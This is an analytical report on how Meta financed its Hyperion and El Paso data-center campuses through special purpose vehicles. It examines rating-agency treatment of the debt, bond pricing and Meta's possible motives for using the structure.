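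## Do rating agencies and bond buyers treat it as Meta's debt?

S&P gave Beignet Investor's bonds a high rating because it expects Meta to back them, but it excludes them from its measure of Meta's debt. Moody's has warned that hyperscalers' reported figures may understate what they owe, though it has announced no adjustment for Hyperion. Meta's own rating was unchanged in the spring of 2026. Bond buyers seem to have treated the bonds mostly as Meta's risk from the start.

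### S&P's two judgments

Beignet Investor hired S&P to analyze the deal. S&P applied its criteria for project finance, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Infrastructure 2.0*. In project finance, lenders rely on the income of a single project. A column in The Information, a technology news site, reported that S&P's analysts considered the deal itself pretty risky and that Meta's backing lowered the risk. MTS quotes S&P as citing a "very strong contractual linkage to Meta".

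MTS goes further and says the bonds would be below investment grade without Meta. That is MTS's own judgment, but the numbers support it. Beignet Investor's expected income is only about 1.12 times its bond payments, so an 11% drop in income would leave it short. Lenders to power plants that sell on the open market usually want a ratio of 1.4 or 1.5.

The bonds' rating therefore depends on Meta's. Clifford Chance groups Hyperion with deals in which "the bond tracks the tenant", and MTS says a one-notch downgrade of Meta would probably lower the bonds from A+ to A. Clifford Chance describes the leases in these deals as running until the bonds mature. Meta has committed to only four years at Hyperion, so its lease fits that description only if Meta keeps renewing.

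S&P also rates Meta, so it had to decide what to include in Meta's adjusted debt, a rating agency's own measure of what a company owes, which adds leases and other obligations to the reported debt. IFR reports that S&P called the site's importance to Meta's business "normally a reason to consolidate", but decided that Meta had enough freedom to leave. S&P also gave the residual value guarantee no weight, citing an outside appraisal that valued the campus well above the amount Meta had guaranteed.

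Meta chose the accounting and EY approved it. S&P decided only what to count when rating Meta, so IFR overstates S&P's influence when it credits this opinion with allowing Meta to move the cost off its balance sheet.

The two judgments are compatible because S&P's rating of the bonds depends on whether someone will pay in every plausible case, while its assessment of Meta's debt depends on how much Meta is likely to pay. The table shows the possible outcomes when the initial leases end in 2033.

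| What happens | Where the bondholders' money comes from | What Meta owes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta renews | Rent | About $12.3 billion over four more years |
| Meta leaves and the campus is worth more than the threshold | A sale or new tenants | Nothing further |
| Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the threshold | The campus plus Meta's payment | The shortfall |

Bondholders have a source of payment in every case in the table, as long as the guaranteed amount stays above the debt, which High Yield Harry reports it is meant to do. Meta pays under the guarantee only in the last case. If S&P thinks that outcome is unlikely, it can rate the bonds highly without counting the guarantee as part of Meta's debt.

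### Is there enough headroom?

The weak point is the appraisal, which is private. Appraisers often value a rented property by dividing its yearly rent by the return that buyers demand. If buyers demanded 8%, a rate chosen only for illustration, Hyperion's average rent of $3.08 billion a year would imply a value of $38.5 billion. That is $13.5 billion above the $25 billion threshold assumed for 2033 in the exit example. But if new tenants would pay only 80% of Meta's rent and buyers demanded 10%, the campus would be worth $24.6 billion, just below the threshold.

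A slump in demand for AI computing would push rents down and required returns up, and would make Meta more likely to leave. An appraisal made in good times, with Meta as the expected tenant, is therefore weak evidence of what the campus would be worth if Meta left during a slump, which is the one case where the guarantee matters. According to High Yield Harry, the project's independent consultant will assess the market value if Meta leaves, so Meta can't choose the number itself.

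*Data Centers*, a slide deck from Columbia Business School (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), likens the guarantee to a bundle of put options. A put option gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price. An option with many years to run has value even if the market price is far above the fixed price, because the market price may fall. By the same reasoning, headroom makes the guarantee cheap for Meta, but not free.

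The amount may still be too small to matter for Meta's rating. If there were a 10% chance of a $10 billion payment, the expected cost would be $1 billion, about four days of Meta's operating income at its early 2026 rate. S&P's figure of zero is a reasonable approximation while the appraisal remains accurate, but it would be a poor one in a slump, which Meta's rating is also supposed to take into account.

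### How many years of rent does S&P count?

MTS, a secondary source, reports that S&P will include eight years of assumed rent in Meta's adjusted debt when the leases begin in 2029. This is the best available figure, but on the same page MTS also describes four years of contracted rent plus eight years of assumed renewals, a total of 12. Its account of the deal draws partly on a Substack writer's reconstruction of S&P's report, and MTS cautions that the reconstruction is not the agency's own text.

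Van Nieuwerburgh writes that S&P counts neither the rent after the first four years nor the guarantee. He and MTS may be describing different dates, because S&P has no Hyperion lease liability to adjust until 2029.

The next table shows how much the choice matters. The rent is discounted at 5.44%, the yield on Meta's 2053 bonds, and assumed to stay at its initial average. The last column divides each amount by $91.6 billion, four times Meta's operating income for the first quarter of 2026.

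| What an agency might count in 2029 | Billions of dollars | Multiple of a year's operating income |
|---|---|---|
| Four years of rent | 10.8 | 0.12 |
| Eight years of rent | 19.5 | 0.21 |
| 12 years of rent | 26.6 | 0.29 |
| All of Beignet Investor's debt | 27.3 | 0.30 |
| 20 years of rent | 37.0 | 0.40 |

If eight years is right, S&P will be stricter than the accounting rules, under which Meta may well record only four. S&P will add about 70% as much to Meta's debt as it would if it included all the bonds. With 12 years, the two amounts would be almost equal. S&P's treatment may therefore turn out to be stricter than "S&P did not consolidate the debt" suggests.

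MTS also cites an estimate by Michael Cembalest, an investment strategist at J.P. Morgan, that S&P's treatment adds about 0.2 to Meta's leverage, or debt as a multiple of yearly earnings. That agrees with the table. MTS then says that counting the full $27.3 billion would add about 3, which can't be right, because that would mean Meta earns only about $9 billion a year. It looks like a misplaced decimal point.

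After eight years of rent, in mid-2037, Beignet Investor would still owe about $20.3 billion under the level-payment schedule. For the 12 years after that, bondholders would depend on more rent from Meta, a payment under the guarantee, or a sale of the campus at a good price. S&P relies on that combination when it rates the bonds A+, but its measure of Meta's debt would include none of it, even if S&P counted the eight years of rent.

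### What Moody's objected to

The February 2026 Moody's report covers Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle. At the end of 2025, these companies had committed to $969 billion of future lease payments, up from $465 billion a year earlier. Leases that had not yet begun made up $662 billion of the total, up from $231 billion.

Moody's calculated that the $662 billion in lease payments equals 113% of the companies' adjusted debt, which puts their combined adjusted debt at about $586 billion. That percentage overstates how much the leases will add to debt because, as Moody's cautions in an endnote, the payments are undiscounted and it will add only their discounted value. For example, if the $662 billion fell due evenly over 15 years, a 5% discount rate would reduce it to about $458 billion, or 78% of adjusted debt.

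Moody's $969 billion total includes $307 billion for leases that have already begun, and it isn't limited to data centers. But *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes all of it as commitments for data centers that companies have yet to build. David Gonzales, who co-wrote the Moody's report, told Lichtenberg that the companies had not "avoided a liability through structuring". He said they hadn't yet received the buildings, and the remaining $662 billion would go on their balance sheets when they did.

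Hyperion accounts for less than 2% of the $662 billion because the total includes only its $12.3 billion of initial rent. It leaves out Meta's $28 billion guarantee and the 16 years of possible renewals. Moody's was objecting to these omissions when it wrote that reported commitments may understate economic risk. The $662 billion will eventually appear in the accounts, but the guarantee and renewals may stay out of them for much longer.

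Moody's normally takes the fair value a company has recorded for a material guarantee and adds it to the company's debt. Companies record no such value for a guarantee inside a lease, so Moody's would have to make its own estimate, based on how long it expects the tenant to stay, what it expects the tenant to pay on leaving, or both.

Adding all the possible rent to the full guarantee would overstate what Meta could owe, since Meta can't stay for 20 years and also leave in 2033. But it could realistically owe some of both if it renewed once, left in 2037 and then had to make a payment under the guarantee.

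### How far apart are the agencies?

IFR presented Moody's report as a break with S&P. Gonzales told the magazine that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". When asked why Moody's had waited more than four months after the deal, he pointed to Meta's February disclosures. IFR reported that Moody's opinion could discourage other companies from similar deals and lead them to borrow more in their own names.

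Moody's and S&P disagree less than that suggests. Moody's accepts that a guarantee like Meta's can reasonably be worth little or nothing before the tenant takes over the building, which is close to S&P's position. S&P wrote that it would keep monitoring the guarantee and "could adjust that over time regardless of accounting treatment". Moody's wrote that it "may" make an adjustment as the leases get closer. Moody's is more worried about renewals and about how little companies will have to disclose after 2029. Neither agency has published a different debt figure for Meta because of Hyperion.

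S&P had a financial interest in the deal because Beignet Investor paid for its analysis. The columnist in The Information recalled that the big agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis and that the companies they rate still pay them, but praised S&P's detailed work on Hyperion. Moody's did not rate these bonds, but issuers pay it for ratings too, so it has the same conflict of interest.

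An IFR opinion column speculated that Moody's doubts explain why only S&P rated the bonds, but MTS points out that Meta may have declined to get a second rating. Meta had consulted both agencies before closing to make sure the deal wouldn't hurt its credit rating, according to Ren's column in Advisor Perspectives.

### Did Meta's own rating move?

On February 27, 2026, four days after its warning, Moody's affirmed Meta's rating at Aa3 with a stable outlook, according to Insider Monkey's *Meta Platforms Inc. (META)*. Aa3 is equivalent to S&P's AA-. Moody's cited Meta's strong position in digital advertising and its roughly 3.6 billion daily users.

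S&P kept its stable outlook on Meta when the company sold $25 billion of bonds that spring, according to Newswav's *Meta raises $25 billion in bond sale after lifting AI spending plan*. Meta had just raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion.

Based on the table above, even 20 years of Hyperion rent would equal less than five months of Meta's operating income, which helps explain these decisions. IFR also thought Moody's report was unlikely to threaten Meta's rating soon and that Oracle, which was only two notches above junk, was at greater risk. Hyperion alone is too small to lower Meta's rating, but a series of such deals might.

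By August, S&P was paying more attention to that possibility. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that six companies, including Meta, will spend more cash than their operations bring in during both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, the year Meta's rent at Hyperion begins. S&P said it was monitoring the treatment of debt-like obligations, among other things, and that guarantees and special purpose vehicles were making credit analysis more complex. But the report was not a rating action, and S&P did not announce a new method for guarantees like Meta's.

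Other researchers report much larger totals than Moody's. The rating agency KBRA counts about $3.2 trillion of commitments and contingent support at seven AI companies. 9fin finds $2.7 trillion off the balance sheets of a group that includes chip makers and satellite operators. Both totals include more than leases, so only part of the difference from Moody's $662 billion reflects growth. Microsoft's off-balance-sheet lease commitments, for example, rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year.

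KBRA recommends analyzing fixed obligations, operating commitments and contingent support separately. This makes sense for Hyperion because Meta must pay the $12.3 billion of initial rent but may never pay anything under the guarantee. KBRA also reports that six of the seven companies it examined have debt, including leases, below 1.5 times their earnings. Companies can therefore have large commitments and strong ratings, at least while earnings hold up.

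### Did bond buyers count it as Meta's risk?

There is good evidence that bond buyers treated it as Meta's debt. In September 2025, before the sale, Bloomberg Law reported that Meta's guarantee had "made all the difference" in getting lenders to compete for the deal. Once the bonds began trading, their extra yield over Meta's own debt fell to about half a percentage point or less. Buyers would be unlikely to have accepted so little if they thought repayment depended mainly on a half-built campus in rural Louisiana.

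Cembalest took the same view in January 2026, urging investors to look past the "financial engineering" and add the SPV's debt to Meta's own (quoted in AdvisorAnalyst's *'Smothering Heights'*, 2026). AdvisorAnalyst adds that with that debt included, Meta's net debt would still be manageable, though no longer trivial. A J.P. Morgan chart (2026) likewise combines the technology companies' new investment-grade bonds with their SPVs' debt.

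The buyers' legal position is weaker than this suggests. High Yield Harry notes that they have no direct security over Meta's corporate assets. Meta also says it lacks power over the venture, which IFR pointed out is not very comforting for someone who bought the bonds as a way to lend to Meta.

Ren's claim that funds then had to sell some of Meta's own bonds is harder to establish, though the mechanism is simple. Suppose a $10 billion fund can hold at most 3% of its assets in any one company's debt, which is $300 million. It owns $200 million of Meta's bonds and buys $250 million of Beignet Investor's. The fund is within its limit if it treats them as separate companies, but if it counts both as Meta, it holds $450 million and must sell $150 million.

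Meta's bonds weakened in October 2025, as Ren's account would predict. But half of that month's 20-point rise in the spread on its 2054 bonds came in a single day around Meta's own $30 billion bond sale, and a large new supply of bonds can push prices down even if no fund has reached a limit. The heavy demand in that sale also suggests that funds weren't generally short of room for Meta's debt, though the few managers who bought most of the Hyperion bonds might have been.

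Funds might also have sold Meta's bonds by choice. At the October prices, a manager who exchanged $1 million of Meta's 20-year bonds for Beignet Investor's would have earned about $13,700 more a year while still relying mainly on Meta for payment. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that Beignet Investor's bonds are outside Bloomberg's main bond indexes. A manager who follows such an index and buys them takes on more Meta risk than the index has, and could correct that by selling some of Meta's own bonds.

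Ren's column gives no figures on holdings or trades that could separate these explanations. US mutual funds disclose what they own, and the Alliance for Affordable Energy has identified 384 funds with Hyperion bonds. A direct test would compare how those funds' holdings of Meta's own bonds changed after October 2025 with the change at similar funds that didn't buy Hyperion bonds. There is good evidence that buyers saw the Hyperion bonds as Meta's risk, but without such a test it is only plausible that they sold Meta's own bonds as a result.

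## Why would Meta pay more than it had to?

Meta says it wanted flexibility and outside capital. When it announced the venture, it wrote that the partnership would support the "speed and flexibility" its data centers require and that Blue Owl could deliver "substantial capital at scale". On January 28, 2026, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li told investors that Meta wanted "long-term flexibility so we can adapt to how the market develops", and that new ownership structures for large data centers were one way to get it. She also said Meta would look for "prudent amounts of cost-efficient external financing".

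"Cost-efficient" is an odd description of debt that cost 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more than Meta's own. Speed is also a weak explanation for Hyperion's financing. Thousands of workers were already on the site when Meta announced the venture, and Beignet Investor sold its bonds at least eight weeks after it was registered, whereas Meta sold $30 billion of its own bonds in a day.

The announcement doesn't mention keeping debt off the balance sheet as a reason, so anyone who suspects that motive has to infer it from Meta's finances and the deal's design.

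### Could Meta have paid for Hyperion itself?

Meta (2026) reported $115.8 billion of cash from operations in 2025 and $72.2 billion of capital spending, which left $43.6 billion of free cash flow. Meta ended the year with $81.6 billion of cash and marketable securities, but $29.9 billion of that came from the October bonds. Its cash-flow statement implies it had only about $46 billion just before the Hyperion deal, against $28.8 billion of debt.

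Free cash flow then fell quickly, to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026) and minus $2.1 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026). The table is in billions of dollars.

| Period | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 91.3 | 39.2 | 52.1 |
| 2025 | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 |
| January–March 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| April–June 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
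| July–September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Based on its 2025 finances, Meta could have paid for Hyperion without a partner. Beignet Investor's $21.6 billion share of the budget, spread evenly until mid-2029, is about $6 billion a year, or a seventh of Meta's 2025 free cash flow. Meta also spent $26.3 billion buying back its own shares in 2025, almost as much as the whole campus will cost. IFR concluded that Meta "does not appear to be constrained by leverage" and that the complexity was self-inflicted.

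But free cash flow overstated what Meta had to spare. Meta cautions that the measure is "not intended to represent our residual cash flow available for discretionary expenditures". In 2025 it also paid $18.4 billion of tax on shares it gave to employees and $5.3 billion of dividends, which left $19.9 billion of free cash flow. On top of the buybacks, it spent $18.3 billion on stakes in private companies and $4.2 billion on acquisitions. Without the October bonds, and ignoring its trading in securities, Meta would have paid out about $26 billion more than it took in.

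The planned sale of Hyperion slightly raised Meta's reported free cash flow. Meta had classified the land and unfinished buildings as held for sale before it formed the venture, and it doesn't count spending on such assets as capital spending or subtract it when calculating free cash flow. It spent $2.4 billion on assets held for sale in 2025, but doesn't disclose how much of that went to Hyperion.

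In the first half of 2026, Meta had only $1.8 billion of free cash flow left after dividends and the tax on employees' shares. In January, when Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, Li had said the business would generate enough cash to fund that year's infrastructure. By October 21 the forecast had risen to $135 billion to $145 billion. Meta had spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so it expected to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three, far more than its operations had produced in any quarter in the table.

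So Meta could have afforded Hyperion when it signed the deal, but its managers probably knew that much larger bills were coming. That is a good reason to raise outside money in October 2025. It doesn't explain why Meta raised the money through Beignet Investor, since Meta's own bonds were cheaper.

### Keeping reported debt low

Meta was willing to report more debt. Its October bonds doubled its long-term debt from $28.8 billion to $58.7 billion in one quarter.

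Meta's debt would have been modest even with the Hyperion loan added. Its operating income before depreciation was $101.9 billion in 2025, and the loan would have raised its debt from about 0.6 times that amount to 0.8 times. A company with so little debt relative to its income has little need to hide $27 billion in borrowing.

Meta's net cash, meaning its cash and securities minus its debt, fell from $22.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $6.6 billion on June 30, 2026. If Meta had paid Beignet Investor's share of the construction costs, it would have had roughly $6 billion less by then, and so almost no net cash, assuming the work proceeds at an even pace. That $6 billion includes the $2.6 billion that Meta received from the venture and would not have received otherwise.

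Investors and rating agencies do watch that measure. In November 2026 Moody's still expected Meta to keep a positive net cash position, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). But Li had already told investors that Meta might eventually hold more debt than cash, so its managers don't seem to have treated zero as a firm limit.

Leasing the campus will make Meta's operating profit lower than owning it would, so Meta can't have chosen to lease only to look more profitable. From 2029 all the rent will count as an operating expense, about $3.1 billion a year at the initial average. If Meta owned the $27 billion campus and the buildings lasted 25 years, it would record about $1.1 billion of depreciation a year, and the interest on its bonds would be subtracted only after operating profit was calculated.

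The deal's structure is the best evidence that Meta wanted to limit its reported debt. A separate borrower, a partner with an 80% stake and leases of only four years all complicate the financing, and together they keep the debt out of Meta's accounts. If Meta didn't care about reported debt, it could have just sold bonds. But no public document shows that its managers chose the structure for this reason, and the same features also provide the flexibility they talk about.

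### Protecting the credit rating

Meta's talks with Moody's and S&P before closing show that it cared about its rating, not that it did the deal to protect it.

This would have been an expensive way for Meta to protect its credit rating. Suppose that borrowing the money directly had lowered the rating by one notch, and that the downgrade had added 0.2 percentage points to the rate on all $58.7 billion of Meta's debt. Meta would have paid an extra $117 million a year, compared with about $374 million of extra interest on the full Hyperion debt. The 0.2 points is an assumption, and applying it to all the debt overstates the effect, because a downgrade doesn't change the interest on bonds a company has already sold.

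The protection is also partial, since S&P reportedly plans to count eight years of Hyperion rent as debt. Even with this protection, S&P had lowered Meta's outlook from stable to negative by November 5, 2026, because AI spending might weaken the company's cash flow, though it kept the rating at AA- (정, 2026, *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*).

Meta's behavior a year after the deal fits this motive better. On October 26, 2026, it announced about $35 billion of stock offerings and a program to sell up to another $60 billion of shares, potentially from early 2027, according to Morningstar's *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026). Selling shares gives away part of all future profits, so a company with a high credit rating normally does it only when it wants to limit its debt. But by then Meta was spending far more than in October 2025, and its motives may have changed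 as its finances did.

### Reaching other lenders

Meta gave a version of this reason when it announced the El Paso venture in July 2026, citing a "disciplined approach to diversifying its infrastructure financing". A company that expects to borrow for years has good reason to avoid depending on one group of investors.

Hyperion's lenders were hardly a new source of money, since the main ones, Pimco and BlackRock, are among the largest buyers of ordinary corporate debt. Only the $2.45 billion from Blue Owl's funds was clearly a different kind of money, because those funds accepted an owner's risk.

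Meta also wasn't running out of buyers for its own bonds. The table shows its dollar bond sales since the Hyperion deal, in billions.

| Sale | Amount | Peak orders | Orders per dollar sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |
| April 2026 | 25 | 96 | 3.8 |
| November 2026 | 15 | 58 | 3.9 |

In October 2025, Meta paid 0.98 percentage points over Treasuries to borrow for 30 years. By November 2026, its premium had risen to 2.2 points on bonds due in 2056, nearly 0.9 points more than in April, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). Beignet Investor had paid almost the same premium in October 2025.

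This makes the Hyperion deal look better in hindsight, but mainly because Meta borrowed early. It could have borrowed just as early in its own name for much less.

The best argument for using a separate borrower is that it may have kept interest rates lower on Meta's later bonds. Meta has sold about $80 billion of bonds since the Hyperion deal, including the euro sale. If borrowing another $27.3 billion under its own name had raised the rate on the whole $107 billion by 0.35 percentage points, Meta would have paid as much as the extra $374 million a year on Beignet Investor's debt. A rise of that size is conceivable over a year in which Meta's spreads more than doubled. But the argument holds only if investors didn't treat Beignet Investor's bonds as Meta debt, and for the most part they did.

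### What is the right to leave worth?

With an ordinary 20-year lease, Meta would still owe 16 years of rent in mid-2033. At the initial average rent, those payments would be worth about $32.4 billion then, or $25.9 billion after subtracting the fifth that Meta receives as part-owner. Under the actual leases, Meta can leave and pay nothing if the campus is worth $30 billion. This saves it less than $25.9 billion, because a tenant with a long lease could sublet such a valuable campus. But Meta avoids the work and risk of finding subtenants.

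If the campus is worth only $5 billion, Meta gains much less by leaving. It pays $20 billion under the guarantee and gives up the use of the $5 billion campus, so it ends up only about $1 billion better off than a tenant who has to stay.

Meta's realistic alternative, though, was to own the campus, and an owner can also leave by selling. To match the money from Beignet Investor and Blue Owl, Meta would have needed to borrow about $28.9 billion at 5.44%. With equal payments over 20 years, it would pay $2.41 billion a year and still owe $25.3 billion in mid-2033. Its rent, net of its share as part-owner, is about $2.46 billion a year, so renting and owning cost nearly the same until then. The next table compares the results of leaving, in billions of dollars, using the same threshold and other assumptions as the earlier 2033 example.

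| Value of the campus | Meta leaves as a tenant | Meta sells as an owner | Advantage of being a tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +1.2 | +4.7 | −3.5 |
| 20 | −4.8 | −5.3 | +0.5 |
| 5 | −19.8 | −20.3 | +0.5 |

Because of the guarantee, Meta gains almost nothing in the two bad cases from having the right to leave. The little it does gain comes from losses that Blue Owl's funds absorb.

The table assumes that the campus sells immediately for its appraised value, and the right is worth more if it doesn't. Suppose the appraiser values the campus at $20 billion, but the best offer is $14 billion. As a tenant, Meta would pay $5 billion under the guarantee and owe nothing more. As an owner, it would lose $11.3 billion. Leaving as a tenant would save it $6.3 billion, worth about $4.2 billion in October 2025. The valuable part of Meta's flexibility at Hyperion is avoiding such a sale, because an owner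 might wait years for a fair price.

The cap could also help Meta. If the threshold had fallen to $20 billion by 2033 and the campus was worth $5 billion, Meta would pay $15 billion, while an owner would lose $20.3 billion. But a threshold so far below the debt would leave the bondholders short, which is hard to reconcile with an A+ rating. The cap would more plausibly help if the site came to cost more in upkeep, taxes and power than it earned. An owner would have to keep paying those bills, whereas Meta's loss under the guarantee would stop at the threshold.

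The extra interest was worth $3.2 billion to $4.3 billion in October 2025 money, and Meta pays all of it only if it stays until 2049. If Meta leaves in 2033 and the sale price falls $6 billion short of the appraisal, it saves $4.2 billion. For the possible saving to balance the possible cost, Meta would have to put the chance of that kind of exit at 43% to 51%. Adding Blue Owl's return to the cost would raise the required chance. Meta could also leave at later dates, but by then it would have paid more of the extra interest, and there would be less debt left to escape.

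Meta is unlikely to have thought there was a 50% chance it would exit on such terms when it was about to build a campus nearly five miles long. The right to leave has some value, but probably much less than Meta paid for the whole arrangement.

### Which reasons hold up?

The evidence supports Meta's claim that it wanted outside capital. Its free cash flow fell almost to zero within a year, and it has since turned to every large source of money available. The lease terms do give Meta flexibility, as claimed, but the guarantee removes most of the benefit in the cases where Meta would need it. There is little support for the idea that Meta needed new lenders.

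Meta probably wanted to keep its reported debt low. This is an inference, but a strong one, because that motive explains features of the deal that a need for cash doesn't. Meta may also have wanted to protect its credit rating, but the evidence for that is weaker. Its managers might reasonably have wanted less debt on the balance sheet before several years of heavy borrowing, even if the ratios in October 2025 didn't make this urgent.

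If Beignet Investor had borrowed at the 5.6% that buyers soon accepted, the extra interest would have cost only $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion in October 2025 money. A 10% to 25% chance of the bad exit described above would have justified that cost. A partner, lower reported debt and a way out could plausibly have been worth that much to Meta. At 6.58%, the same package is hard to justify by any of the reasons Meta has given.

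## Has the structure been repeated, and at what price?

Meta used the same structure again nine months after Hyperion, at a higher cost. In July 2026 Sopaipilla Investor, an SPV on BlackRock's side of the deal, sold $12.55 billion of bonds to finance a Meta data center campus in El Paso, Texas. The bonds yielded 7.534%, almost a percentage point more than Beignet Investor's. Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026) describes this yield as more common in junk bonds.

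### The El Paso deal

As with Hyperion, Meta owns 20% of the venture, Project Sopaipilla Holdings, and Sopaipilla Investor owns the other 80%. Meta agreed to put in land and unfinished construction worth about $2.3 billion and take back about $1 billion in cash, while BlackRock's side put in about $4.9 billion. S&P analyst Viviane Gosselin called the deal almost a replica of the previous one, according to 赵.

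| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Bond sale | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Capacity | 2.064 gigawatts | About 1 gigawatt |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.55 billion |
| Equity from Meta's partner | $2.45 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Yield at sale | 6.58% | 7.53% |
| Spread over Treasuries (basis points) | 225 | 287.5 |
| Ratings | A+ (S&P) | A+ (S&P), AA- (Fitch and KBRA) |
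| Final repayment | May 2049 | November 2048 |
| Leases | Four years, renewable up to 20 | Four years, renewable up to 20 |
| Highest guarantee threshold | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |

The El Paso coupon should be close to 7.5%, because borrowers usually sell such bonds at or near face value. Gambale and Barbuscia (2026) reported in *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* that the banks initially offered $12.3 billion of bonds. Like Hyperion's, the bonds amortize and went only to large institutions, according to Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026).

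S&P rated the El Paso bonds one notch below Meta because bondholders have no direct claim on the campus. It otherwise considered their credit quality close to Meta's, citing a "substantial level of risk transfer to Meta", according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* (2026). Fitch and KBRA gave the bonds the same rating as Meta, whereas only S&P had rated Hyperion's bonds. Moody's, which had criticized this kind of lease, did not rate the El Paso bonds.

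Some of the El Paso terms also help to explain Hyperion. Meta disclosed that each El Paso lease has four options to extend, each lasting four years if they are equal. Finance chief Susan Li told investors that "these partnerships" let Meta review its computing needs every four years. The plural suggests that she meant Hyperion too, so the exit dates estimated for it above (2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045) are probably right. Rent at El Paso starts in 2028, so Meta could first leave in 2032, a year before it could first leave Hyperion. A slump in those years could make both guarantees come due at nearly the same time.

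Sopaipilla Investor's budget supports the earlier explanation of why Beignet Investor borrowed more than its share of the building costs. It has about $14.2 billion, made up of $12.55 billion of debt, $1.3 billion of equity and an expected $300 million of interest on its unspent cash, but its 80% share of the development cost is only $11.2 billion. Interest on the bonds is about $946 million a year, or $2.2 billion by November 2028, which would use up most of the difference.

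Meta again bears most of the construction risk. 赵 reports that Meta will pay any costs above 105% of the original budget. But if a serious accident delays the project by more than 18 months, Meta can end the leases without penalty. The promise to cover overruns in the Hyperion deal also excludes disasters, so bondholders in both deals carry some of the risk from such events.

### The premium over Meta's own bonds

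The yield on the second deal was 95 basis points higher than on the first. About 33 of those came from a rise in Treasury yields, which affected every borrower. The other 62 came from the wider spread.

Meta's own spreads had also widened, so the premium for using an SPV rose by less than 62 basis points. Meta didn't sell bonds of its own that week, so its rate has to be estimated. The DESK reports that the average spread on Meta's bonds widened by 44.6 points in a year, but some of that came before Meta's October 2025 sale, when it paid 88 points over Treasuries on 20-year bonds. By April 2026, its spread on long bonds was about 30 points higher than in October. A 20-year spread of 115 to 135 points in July fits both figures.

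The next table gives spreads over Treasuries in basis points.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own 20-year bonds | 88 | 115–135 (estimate) |
| Hyperion bonds when sold | 225 | – |
| Hyperion bonds in trading | about 126 | about 248 |
| El Paso bonds when sold | – | 287.5 |
| El Paso bonds in early trading | – | about 260 |

The 126-point figure uses the 5.59% yield at which Hyperion's bonds traded soon after the sale. The 248-point figure is based on Bloomberg's report, carried by Advisor Perspectives, that the El Paso bonds yielded about 0.4 percentage points more than Hyperion's when the El Paso bonds went on sale. 李 puts the El Paso spread at 275 points and the gap between the two at 50, which gives the 225 points mentioned earlier for Hyperion's bonds in July.

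The El Paso bonds paid roughly 150 to 175 basis points more than Meta's own bonds at sale, a modest increase from the 137-basis-point premium at Hyperion.

The El Paso bonds gained much less than Hyperion's once trading began. Hyperion's yield premium over Meta's 20-year bonds had dropped from 137 basis points to about 38 within days, because Beignet Investor had sold its bonds too cheaply. El Paso's dropped only to somewhere between 125 and 145. On the level-payment assumption used for Hyperion, the El Paso bonds initially rose by about 2.4 points in price, or $0.3 billion on the whole issue, compared with about $2.7 billion for Hyperion's. The banks priced the second sale much closer to what investors would accept, but by then investors wanted far more extra yield to hold this sort of debt.

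If Sopaipilla Investor pays only interest until November 2028 and then makes 20 equal yearly payments, the premium will add $2.9 billion to $3.3 billion of interest over the life of the debt. Discounted to July 2026, the extra interest is $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion, or 14% to 16% of the amount borrowed. The equivalent figure for Hyperion is 14%, measured against Meta's 20-year bonds.

### The deal, Meta's credit or the market?

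The deal's terms explain very little of the higher price. BlackRock's funds put in slightly more equity for each dollar of debt than Blue Owl's did, the guarantee starts a little further above the debt, and two more agencies gave high ratings. Once the El Paso bonds were trading, they yielded only about 12 basis points more than Hyperion's, which is less than lenders would have wanted if they had seen something wrong with El Paso in particular.

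The spread narrowed by about 27 points from its original level in early trading, which suggests that BlackRock had to offer a discount to sell so much debt at once. Orders reached just $20 billion, or 1.6 times the bonds on offer, compared with an average of about four times for bond sales that year. Alphabet had raised its spending forecast a few days earlier, which renewed doubts about whether AI investments would pay off. Gambale and Barbuscia also mention a surge in oil prices as the war in Iran escalated.

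Meta's credit accounts for part of the longer-term change in the spread on Hyperion's bonds. That spread widened by about 122 basis points between the bonds' first trades and July 2026, while Meta's own 20-year spread widened by an estimated 27 to 47 basis points, or between a fifth and two-fifths as much. The widening in Meta's spread may not be specific to the company, since investors were also selling other technology companies' bonds.

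Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026), a trade magazine article, argues that Meta's creditworthiness had not deteriorated and that investors were charging more for the project's risks. That explains most of the increase, but Meta's own bonds had also weakened. Later, in November, Meta paid 1.4 times what Alphabet, its closest rival, did to borrow in euros (Ehsan, 2026, *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*).

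The remaining 75 to 95 points come from investors charging more for data center debt held in an SPV. The first trades in Hyperion's bonds involved only a small part of the issue, and their prices may have been too high, so the real increase was probably smaller. The simplest explanation is supply. Bank of America counted $270 billion of new AI-related bonds by early July 2026, nearly twice the total for all of 2025, according to 李. A fund that already holds a lot of this debt will want a higher yield to buy more, even if it thinks the latest project is sound. Investors might also have become more worried that data centers will lose their value, and the spread alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

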